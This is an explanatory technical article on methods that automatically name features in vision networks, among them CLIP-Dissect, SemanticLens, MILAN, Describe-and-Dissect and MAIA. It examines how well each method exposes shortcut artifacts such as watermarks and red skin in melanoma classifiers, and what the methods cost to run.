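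The researchers put the three concepts on the spurious list, along with carts and various kinds of scenery. They then generated pictures containing carts, palm trees or Indian people, but no oxen. When the pictures contained only one of these, the network's "ox" score still separated them from real ox photos almost perfectly, with an AUC above 0.98. When they contained all three, the AUC fell to 0.91, and "ox" was among the network's top five guesses for more than half of them. This test helps show how often the network will make a mistake, which a neuron's name and relevance don't show.

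They also compared the network's neurons with lists of valid concepts for 26 other classes. In every class, some of the relevant neurons responded to the background or to something spurious, such as snow for "shovel" and a child for "screwdriver".

### Finding shortcuts in skin-cancer detection

Both studies also looked for shortcuts in models that detect melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, in close-up photos of skin. The photos come from ISIC, a public collection, and some show rulers, sticking plasters or reddened skin around the spot, none of which should decide the diagnosis.

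In the SemanticLens study, Dreyer and colleagues audited a VGG-16, an older type of convolutional network, using a version of CLIP trained on skin photos. They based the melanoma list on the ABCDE rule, which tells doctors to look for asymmetry, an irregular border, varied colour, a large diameter and change over time. The spurious list contained artifacts known from earlier research, including hair, rulers, plasters, red skin and pen marks. They found neurons for red skin and blue plasters that strongly supported "not melanoma". Neurons for measuring scales supported "melanoma" slightly more than "not melanoma".

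The researchers tried deleting 40 of the 512 neurons in the last hidden layer. Separately, they tried removing photos with artifacts from the training data and retraining the network while pasting artifacts on random photos. Both corrections improved accuracy on clean photos, with accuracy on melanomas rising from 71.4% to 72.8%. Retraining also made the network much less sensitive to the artifacts, but deleting the neurons helped only slightly. After the deletion, adding a red tint still reduced accuracy on photos without melanoma by more than 20%.

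One explanation is that other neurons also responded to redness but had different names, so the deletion missed them. That would be a serious weakness in using names to decide what to remove. But the deleted red-skin neurons supported "not melanoma", so extra redness should have raised accuracy on those photos, not lowered it. The tint covered the whole photo, including the spot, so it may also have lowered accuracy by changing the spot's colour and contrast.

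*From What to How* audited a simpler model, a linear classifier trained on the image vectors of the same skin-photo CLIP. Two of the most influential dictionary features responded to red or pink backgrounds, and they supplied on average 4.9% and 2.8% of the classifier's output. When Dreyer and colleagues strengthened the red in the test photos, the classifier moved towards "not melanoma", as the features' role would predict:

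| Test photos | Original | More red |
|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 80.5% correct | 59.9% correct |
| Not melanoma | 68.1% correct | 82.8% correct |

To correct the classifier, they calculated a "red direction" by subtracting the average vector of photos on which one of the red features was weak from the average vector of photos on which it was strong. They then retrained the classifier while shifting each vector by a random amount along this direction:

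$$x'=x+\alpha\,(p-0.5)\,u_{\text{red}}$$

Here p is a random number between 0 and 1, and α, which sets the size of the shifts, was 0.5. Since redness now varied at random, it was less useful for the diagnosis. After the correction, strengthening the red lowered accuracy on melanomas by 5.1 percentage points instead of 20.6.

The red feature then counted slightly towards melanoma. The researchers consider this valid if the spot itself is red, because some melanomas are red. An auditor therefore can't decide from a name like "shades of red" alone whether a feature is spurious, because the name doesn't specify where in the photo the red has to be.

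In both melanoma studies, the auditors found the artifacts because the list had suitable words for them. Labels such as "red skin", "ruler" and "shades of red" matched the features well, and relevance showed that the features mattered. These results support searching for known artifacts by name, but they provide little evidence that a poor match reveals unknown ones.

### What else gets a low score

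Many features with low scores aren't artifacts. When Dreyer and colleagues compared the neurons of a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet with their lists of valid and spurious concepts, they found many that matched neither. Some of these responded to several unrelated things. Others had an abstract but legitimate meaning, such as a grey or silvery texture. A feature for a rare concept can also score low. The ResNet-50 has a neuron for bioluminescence, the light that some living things give off, and this neuron would match few words on a list of everyday objects.

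A second measure, clarity, can help separate these cases. It is the average cosine similarity between all pairs of a feature's example images, so it is high when CLIP gives the images similar embeddings. In user studies with more than 200 participants, its correlation with people's judgements was above 0.74. If a feature has high clarity and a low alignment score, its images probably share something the list has no word for.

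*From What to How* sorts its low-scoring examples by clarity for this reason. Most features in ViT-L/14 had unexpectedly low clarity, so a cutoff on alignment alone would have flagged many features with no visible theme. Because activation correlated with clarity (0.75), requiring strong activation also removes many of these.

Clarity is less useful for watermarks. The table shows what one would expect for five features if the vocabulary contains only ordinary objects:

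| The feature responds to | Top-activating images | Clarity | Best alignment score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | Dogs | High | High |
| Clip art | Simple drawings | High | Low |
| A watermark | Many different things | Low | Low |
| A watermark | Apples | High | High |
| Nothing in particular | Many different things | Low | Low |

Clarity and alignment together identify only the clip-art feature. A watermark feature with varied images looks meaningless because CLIP mostly compares the objects in the pictures. An auditor who skips low-clarity features to save time will miss the watermark feature.

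### Artifacts that score well

The watermark feature with apple images is mislabeled "apple" but passes every check in the table. Raising the cutoff far enough to flag it would also flag real apple detectors.

SemanticLens has an advantage here because it keeps the scores for the two lists separate. Suppose a watermark neuron's images all show oxen, and its best scores are 0.06 for "short, rough fur" and 0.03 for "copyright watermark". Nearest-word naming would return only "short, rough fur". The SemanticLens audit shows that both scores are above zero, which gives the auditor a reason to look more closely. This works only if the watermark is on the spurious list and CLIP has learned to connect the words with the pattern, so it doesn't help with artifacts that nobody has thought of.

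Filtering by relevance can also hide artifacts. In the ox audit, Dreyer and colleagues considered only neurons whose relevance reached 2.8% on at least one test photo of an ox. For the carton class, the same procedure would use test photos without the Chinese watermark. A neuron that detects the watermark would have little effect on those photos and would probably be filtered out, even if it strongly affects the network's answers on other photos. Calculating relevance on the training photos would avoid this.

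### Choosing a cutoff

The SemanticLens study uses several cutoffs for the score after the empty-prompt subtraction. It uses zero in the audit, 0.01 in the analysis of how the network recognises an ox, and 0.025 to count the concepts in each layer. *From What to How* lets the user choose the cutoff.

These numbers don't mean the same thing in every CLIP model, because models can differ in temperature. Dividing the difference between two similarities by the temperature gives the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that CLIP assigns to the two texts. For a single image, each cutoff therefore requires the label to be a certain number of times more probable than the empty prompt:

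| Cutoff | Temperature 0.01 | Temperature 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.01 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 0.025 | 12.2 | 3.5 |

The cutoff of 0.025 is much less strict at the higher temperature. The calculation is only approximate for a feature, because averaging several image vectors also changes the scale of the scores.

A cutoff of zero avoids the problem with temperature but depends heavily on the empty prompt. Nothing in CLIP's training makes an empty text a neutral description of an image. If a model places the empty prompt far from all images, nearly every word scores higher and few features get flagged, but if a model places it close to them, the cutoff flags many features that have good names.

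Cutoffs for clarity have a similar weakness. *From What to How* measures clarity with MobileCLIP-S2 and treats values below 0.4 as low. In the CLIP model that Liang and colleagues examined, random pairs of photos had an average similarity of 0.47, so by that cutoff a feature with completely unrelated images would count as moderately clear.

An auditor can set a separate cutoff for each CLIP model and vocabulary by using features known to have no meaning. One way to imitate such features is to draw many random groups of 30 probe images, average the vectors in each group, and record each group's best alignment score. If 95% of the groups score below 0.02, for instance, a feature that scores 0.015 fits its name no better than random pictures would. This also adjusts for vocabulary length, because a longer list raises the random groups' scores too.

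To test whether the cutoff can detect a missing word, the auditor can take features whose right names are known, such as a classifier's output neurons, and label each one with and without the right name in the vocabulary. If most scores drop below the cutoff when the name is missing, a low score is a useful warning. If most of the replacement names score nearly as well as the right ones did, for example "prague" in place of "bridge", no cutoff will reveal that the right word is missing.

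## Do free-text descriptions avoid these errors?

Some naming methods have a model write the description instead of choosing from a word list. This avoids errors caused by missing vocabulary, so a feature that responds to suspension bridges can get that name even if nobody listed the phrase. It doesn't help when every top-activating image of a watermark feature shows an apple, because a model captioning those images will also describe apples. Only some of the newer methods then test their descriptions on other images.

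### MILAN

In *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022), Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues trained a captioner specifically for neurons. For each of about 20,000 neurons from seven vision models, they collected the 15 images that activated it most and highlighted the regions where it was active. Three people per neuron then described what the regions had in common.

The method, MILAN, trains two models on these descriptions. One estimates p(d|E), the probability that a person would describe the set of regions E with the text d. The other estimates p(d), the probability of that text for any neuron. MILAN then searches for 50 likely descriptions and picks the one with the highest WPMI (with λ = 0.2), a score CLIP-Dissect also uses. But MILAN learns p(d) from the human descriptions, so a neuron's name doesn't depend on which other neurons the auditor names with it.

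MILAN can produce descriptions such as "the top boundaries of horizontal objects", which no common word list contains. It also never compares an image vector with a text vector, so the modality gap and the biases of CLIP's text encoder don't affect it. Its errors come instead from weaknesses in its own training data. MILAN described brass instruments as "noodle dishes", and a neuron for sea life as "similar color patterns". It labeled a neuron that responds to the crowd "athletes", describing what surrounds the highlighted regions rather than the regions themselves.

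The human descriptions are also a poor standard for judging these methods. *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (Bai, Iyer and colleagues, 2024) compared the output of three naming methods with human descriptions of 103 neurons whose annotators agreed relatively well. Giving every neuron the description "depictions" beat all three methods on average. When people's descriptions vary this much, a vague phrase is the safest guess, which may be why MILAN's own output is often vague. The variation also makes small differences in this score hard to interpret. For example, *DeViL* (2023), a later captioner trained on the same descriptions, scored 0.382 against MILAN's 0.362.

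### A planted artifact

Hernandez and colleagues also tested MILAN on an artifact they had planted. They trained a ResNet-18 on ten ImageNet classes, with 1,000 photos each, and wrote the correct class name in the top left corner of half the photos. In the test photos, the name in the corner was random and usually wrong. The network got 58.8% of these right, compared with 69.9% of photos without misleading text.

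They then had MILAN describe 1,024 of the network's neurons and found 300 whose descriptions contained "text", "word" or "letter". Deleting 13 of these, starting with those that mattered least for ordinary accuracy, raised accuracy on the misleading photos by 4.9 percentage points. Deleting neurons in the same order regardless of their descriptions gained less than one point, so the descriptions helped to find the right neurons. The researchers used the misleading photos to decide when to stop deleting. When they didn't, the gain was 3.1 points.

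The corrected network still made more mistakes than it did on photos without misleading text. Some text neurons may have had other descriptions, which the experiment didn't count. The set-up also made the text easier for MILAN to describe. Lettering in a corner is away from the object, so the highlighted region contains little else, whereas a watermark across an apple leaves the fruit visible underneath. Class names in plain type are also easier to recognise as text than a faint logo. The experiment didn't include CLIP-Dissect, so it doesn't show which method is better at finding artifacts.

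### Describe-and-Dissect, step by step

Bai and colleagues wanted free descriptions without training a new captioner. Their method, Describe-and-Dissect, combines existing models in three steps.

The first step adds close-ups to the probe images. For each top-activating image, an algorithm splits the neuron's activation map into a high and a low region. It chooses the threshold that maximises

$$W_b W_f(\mu_b-\mu_f)^2$$

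where W_b and W_f are the shares of the map below and above the threshold, and μ_b and μ_f are the average activations there. The method crops the image to the largest high regions and keeps both the crops and the full images.

Keeping both the crops and the full images doesn't always help. Bai and colleagues describe an early-layer neuron whose crops show only blue, while the full images suggest "aquatic". They consider "aquatic" the better description, but the neuron may just detect blue, like the neuron discussed earlier that CLIP-Dissect called "underwater".

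In the second step, the image-captioning model BLIP describes each top-activating image. A language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, shortens the captions and then writes five candidate descriptions of what most of them have in common. Either model can leave out an artifact. BLIP sometimes mentions lettering, such as "the word sofy" on a toy tractor. But GPT-3.5 Turbo is instructed to delete "any unnecessary details" when it shortens the captions, so it may omit a watermark on a photo of an apple.

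The third step tests the candidates. An image generator, Stable Diffusion, draws ten pictures for each one, and the method ranks all 50 by how strongly they activate the neuron. A candidate's result is the average of the squared ranks of its five best pictures, so ranks 1 to 5 would give (1 + 4 + 9 + 16 + 25)/5 = 11, the best possible value. The method then sorts the five candidates by this result and calculates

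$$\text{score}=(5-\text{place})\times E$$

where E is the average cosine similarity, according to CLIP's image encoder, between the generated pictures and the original top-activating images.

CLIP therefore still helps to pick the name. It compares images only with images, so neither the modality gap nor a word prior can affect the result. But it still pays most attention to objects. Here is an invented case for a watermark neuron whose top images all show apples:

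| Candidate | Place by activation | 5 − place | E | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| watermarked photos | 1 | 4 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| green apples | 2 | 3 | 0.70 | 2.10 |

The neuron responds most to the generated images of watermarks, but "green apples" ranks first because the generated images of apples look more like the original images. The runner-up overtakes the first candidate whenever its E is more than a third higher.

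An auditor can leave E out with little loss of quality. In a small test with volunteers, descriptions chosen by squared ranks alone had an average rating of 3.91 out of 5, compared with 3.93 for those chosen with E. Even without E, the method can choose "watermarked photos" only if that description is among the five candidates and the generator draws a watermark that activates the neuron.

### Up to four times better?

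Bai and colleagues say that their descriptions are up to 2–4 times better than those of other methods, based on a study with crowd workers. Each worker saw the ten images that most activated a neuron and four descriptions, one from each method, then rated each description from 1 to 5 and chose the best. The study covered 800 hidden neurons of a ResNet-50 and 200 of a ResNet-18, with three workers per neuron.

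| | Network Dissection | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | Describe-and-Dissect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, mean rating | 3.14 | 3.21 | 3.67 | 4.15 |
| ResNet-50, chosen as best | 12.7% | 13.3% | 23.1% | 50.9% |
| ResNet-18, mean rating | 3.33 | 3.14 | 3.52 | 4.14 |
| ResNet-18, chosen as best | 12.6% | 13.3% | 19.4% | 54.7% |

The "2–4 times" figure fits the shares of first choices, since workers chose Describe-and-Dissect 2.2 to 2.8 times as often as CLIP-Dissect and about four times as often as the other two methods. In the ratings, it leads CLIP-Dissect by about half a point. *Describe-and-Dissect* (2024), the first version of the paper, reports that in ResNet-50 this lead shrinks from 0.53 points in the first block to 0.39 in the last, where single words describe the neurons better than in the first.

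The researchers discarded about a quarter of the responses because the worker's choice of best description contradicted the worker's own ratings. They advise treating such comparisons with caution, since the choice of images to show can favour one method.

This study, like the earlier ones, measured only recall, so it couldn't penalise broad descriptions, which is a more serious problem for an auditor. Describe-and-Dissect does produce such descriptions. For example, it called a neuron with no clear theme "patterned items". "Green apples" would also get a perfect score for the watermark neuron under the study's measure.

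The ranking is different for output neurons, whose correct names are known. The table shows how close in meaning the descriptions of ResNet-50's output neurons were to the class names. The CLIP-Dissect figures are the ones Oikarinen and Weng measured with the 20,000 common words.

| Method | Similarity, sentence encoder | Similarity, CLIP text encoder |
|---|---|---|
| MILAN | 0.28 | 0.71 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.46 | 0.76 |
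| CLIP-Dissect | 0.53 | 0.79 |

Bai and colleagues left CLIP-Dissect out of this comparison because its word list can contain the right answer. That would be a decisive reason if the list were made up of class names, but it consists of common words and lacks many class names. The comparison is also biased against free descriptions, because extra words can lower their similarity to a short class name. Still, it provides no evidence that free text is more accurate when the feature is an ordinary object.

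Free captions may not be the reason Describe-and-Dissect works on these neurons. When the researchers replaced BLIP's caption for each image with the nearest of the 20,000 words and changed nothing else, the sentence-encoder similarity fell only from 0.46 to 0.45. In the middle layers, though, they found that single words limited the descriptions considerably.

### When 853 neurons are called "fishing"

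Free-text descriptions can also use the same word too often. Bai and colleagues described the neurons in the last layer of a ResNet-50 trained to classify land use in satellite images. The concept "fishing" accounted for 41.65% of the neurons, or about 853 of 2,048, and "pink" and "purple" accounted for another 29.74%.

Deleting all the "fishing" neurons did not change the accuracy on any of the ten classes, and Bai and colleagues conclude that the neurons are irrelevant to the task. Perhaps the neurons are hardly ever active on satellite images, in which case "fishing" may be just the method's output when there is nothing to describe. A language model told to state a concept will output one even then, just as an argmax always returns a word.

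Deleting the "pink" and "purple" neurons lowered average accuracy from 95.3% to 24.3%. The researchers see this as evidence of a spurious correlation, because these colours seem to have nothing to do with land use. But the names could be wrong or incomplete. The method probed the network with everyday photos as well as satellite images, and a neuron that responds to pink things in photos may respond to something different in a satellite image of a forest. Removing 30% of a layer might also lower accuracy a lot whatever those neurons detect, and the experiment has no control that removes the same number of neurons at random.

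### Images that don't activate the feature

The apple problem arises because the top-activating images have two things in common. Similar images that don't activate the feature can show which of the two matters. FALCON (Kalibhat et al., 2023) uses this idea. Bai and colleagues describe it as similar to CLIP-Dissect, except that it crops the images to the active regions and also looks for images that resemble the top-activating ones but activate the feature only weakly.

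For the watermark neuron, the comparison images would be apples without a watermark. Suppose CLIP scores the watermarked apples at 0.08 for "apple" and 0.05 for "watermark", and the clean apples at 0.08 and 0.00. Only the "watermark" score differs, so a method that names the difference would choose "watermark". This works only if the probe images include clean apples and CLIP has learned the word. FALCON's labels are single words or sets of words, so they give less detail than free text. It also crops images, so it misses concepts that involve the whole image.

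MAIA, which Rott Shaham and colleagues introduced in 2024, can make the missing images itself. It is an agent, a language model that can see images and run code. *AnyBottle* (2026) uses MAIA to label dictionary features and includes the agent's instructions, which let it look at the top-activating images, generate pictures from text, edit existing pictures, and measure how strongly the feature responds to each. The agent forms a hypothesis, tests it, revises it, and writes a description when it is confident or after 25 rounds.

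With these tools, MAIA can run the paste-and-remove test for watermarks even if no person suspects one. It could erase the watermark from an apple, measure a drop in activation and reject the description "apple". Of the methods here, it comes closest to removing the cause of the error. But it tests only the hypotheses it proposes. If it misses the faint lettering, it may generate a few apples, find a low activation and settle on "apples on a plain background". The instructions in *AnyBottle* also recommend one to three prompts or edits at a time, so a single badly edited picture can lead to a wrong description.

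*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) builds on MAIA to find the visual attributes that a model depends on. It can use newer models, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of an early version of GPT-4 with vision. One of its tools lists what a set of images has in common, including features unrelated to meaning, and another describes the regions where a neuron was active. Both tools should make the agent more likely to notice a watermark.

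### Replacing hand-drawn masks

Network Dissection's overlap scores depend on objects that people outlined by hand. La Rosa and Gilpin's *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neurons* replaces these outlines with the output of an open-vocabulary segmentation model. The user writes a list of concepts, and the model assigns each pixel to the concept that fits it best. A search then looks for the combination of up to three concepts, such as "(cat AND white) OR dog", that best matches the neuron's active regions. This means a neuron with two meanings can get a name that covers both.

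On a scene classifier, the model's outlines did about as well as human ones. For each neuron's highest range of activations, the average IoU, here calculated over pixels, was 0.079 with the model's outlines and 0.070 with human ones. No suitable human outlines existed for a classifier of bird species. Probing it with outlined photos of everyday scenes gave an average IoU of 0.052, compared with 0.077 for the model's outlines on bird photos. People also rated the explanations from the bird photos as far more relevant, at 4.30 against 1.51.

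For features that respond to artifacts, overlap has an advantage over captions because it also counts the objects that the feature ignores. Suppose each photo is a grid of 100 squares, where an apple covers 30 and a watermark covers six, four of them on the apple. If every apple photo is watermarked, a neuron active exactly on the watermark has an intersection over union (IoU) with "apple" of 4/32, or 0.125. In ImageNet's granny smith class, more than 23 photos lack the iStockphoto watermark for each one that has it. Including them lowers the IoU to about 0.005, well below the 0.04 that Network Dissection requires.

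However, this method still depends on a list of words that the user supplies. If "watermark" is not on the list, the segmentation model assigns those pixels to something else. Many such models also rely on CLIP or similar models to connect regions with words, so they may draw bad outlines for a word that CLIP has learned badly. And because the method looks for overlap, it can only name things that have a location, which excludes a grainy texture or a tint over the whole photo.

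### Describers from 2026

Current vision-language models can take several images at once and describe what they share, so separate captioning and summarising steps are unnecessary. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) shows such a model up to five top-activating samples, each an image with a text, and asks for a one-sentence description. The model then sorts new samples, some that activate the feature and some random, by whether they match the description. An F1-score measures how well this sorting agrees with the feature's activations. In early results, adding a heatmap of where the model's attention fell typically raised the score by about 0.2.

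A heatmap can draw attention to a watermark in the corner, but the F1-score doesn't reliably show when a description has missed one. If every sample that activates a feature shows a watermarked apple, the description "green apples" matches all of them and almost none of the random samples, so it gets a nearly perfect score. The mistake would show up only if the samples also included apples without watermarks. The instructions also forbid hedging, so the model can't answer that it sees no common theme.

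*Letting the neural code speak* (2026) studies neurons in the macaque visual cortex through digital twins, neural networks that imitate the neurons' responses, so its method would also suit an artificial network. The method captions both images that activate a neuron strongly and images that activate it weakly, writes a hypothesis about what excites and what suppresses the neuron, and generates new images from that hypothesis. In the visual area V4, images meant to excite a neuron pushed 96.1% of the neurons above the 95th percentile of their responses to natural images, compared with about 10% for random images.

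This is a stronger test than a rating, because a wrong description like "apple" should fail it. But descriptions that are too narrow can still pass, as they can with CoSy.

In their descriptions of the procedure, none of these three 2026 papers reports a comparison with CLIP-Dissect on the same features, which would show whether better vision-language models give better names. Bai and colleagues replaced models in their own method with newer ones, and their results suggest that newer models aren't always better. BLIP-2 sometimes missed simple patterns in early layers that BLIP had described. GPT-4o, used for both captioning and summarising, gave similar results in many cases and worse results where BLIP's captions were better.

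### What a description costs

Oikarinen and Weng timed several methods on five layers of ResNet-50, which have 3,904 neurons in total, using a Tesla P100, a graphics processor from 2016. Bai and colleagues report that Describe-and-Dissect takes an average of 38.8 seconds per neuron on a newer processor, the Tesla V100. At that rate, the same five layers would take about 42 hours.

| Method | Time for 3,904 neurons | Processor |
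|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Dissect | 3 min 50 s | P100 |
| MILAN | 55 min 30 s | P100 |
| Network Dissection | more than 4 hours | P100 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | about 42 hours (calculated) | V100 |

On one V100, Bai and colleagues' method would take about 13 days to describe a dictionary of 30,000 features, though they hadn't optimised it for speed and several processors can share the work. MAIA's total computation is harder to predict because it depends on when the agent stops. At the limit of 25 rounds per feature, the same dictionary would require 750,000 rounds, each with at least one call to a large model.

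An auditor therefore has time to use the slower methods on only some features. Describing 100 features with Describe-and-Dissect takes about 65 minutes. If the auditor picks those 100 by looking for suspicious CLIP names, a watermark feature called "apple" won't be among them. If the auditor instead picks the features that most influence the model's output on photos containing the artifact, the slower method may correct the name.
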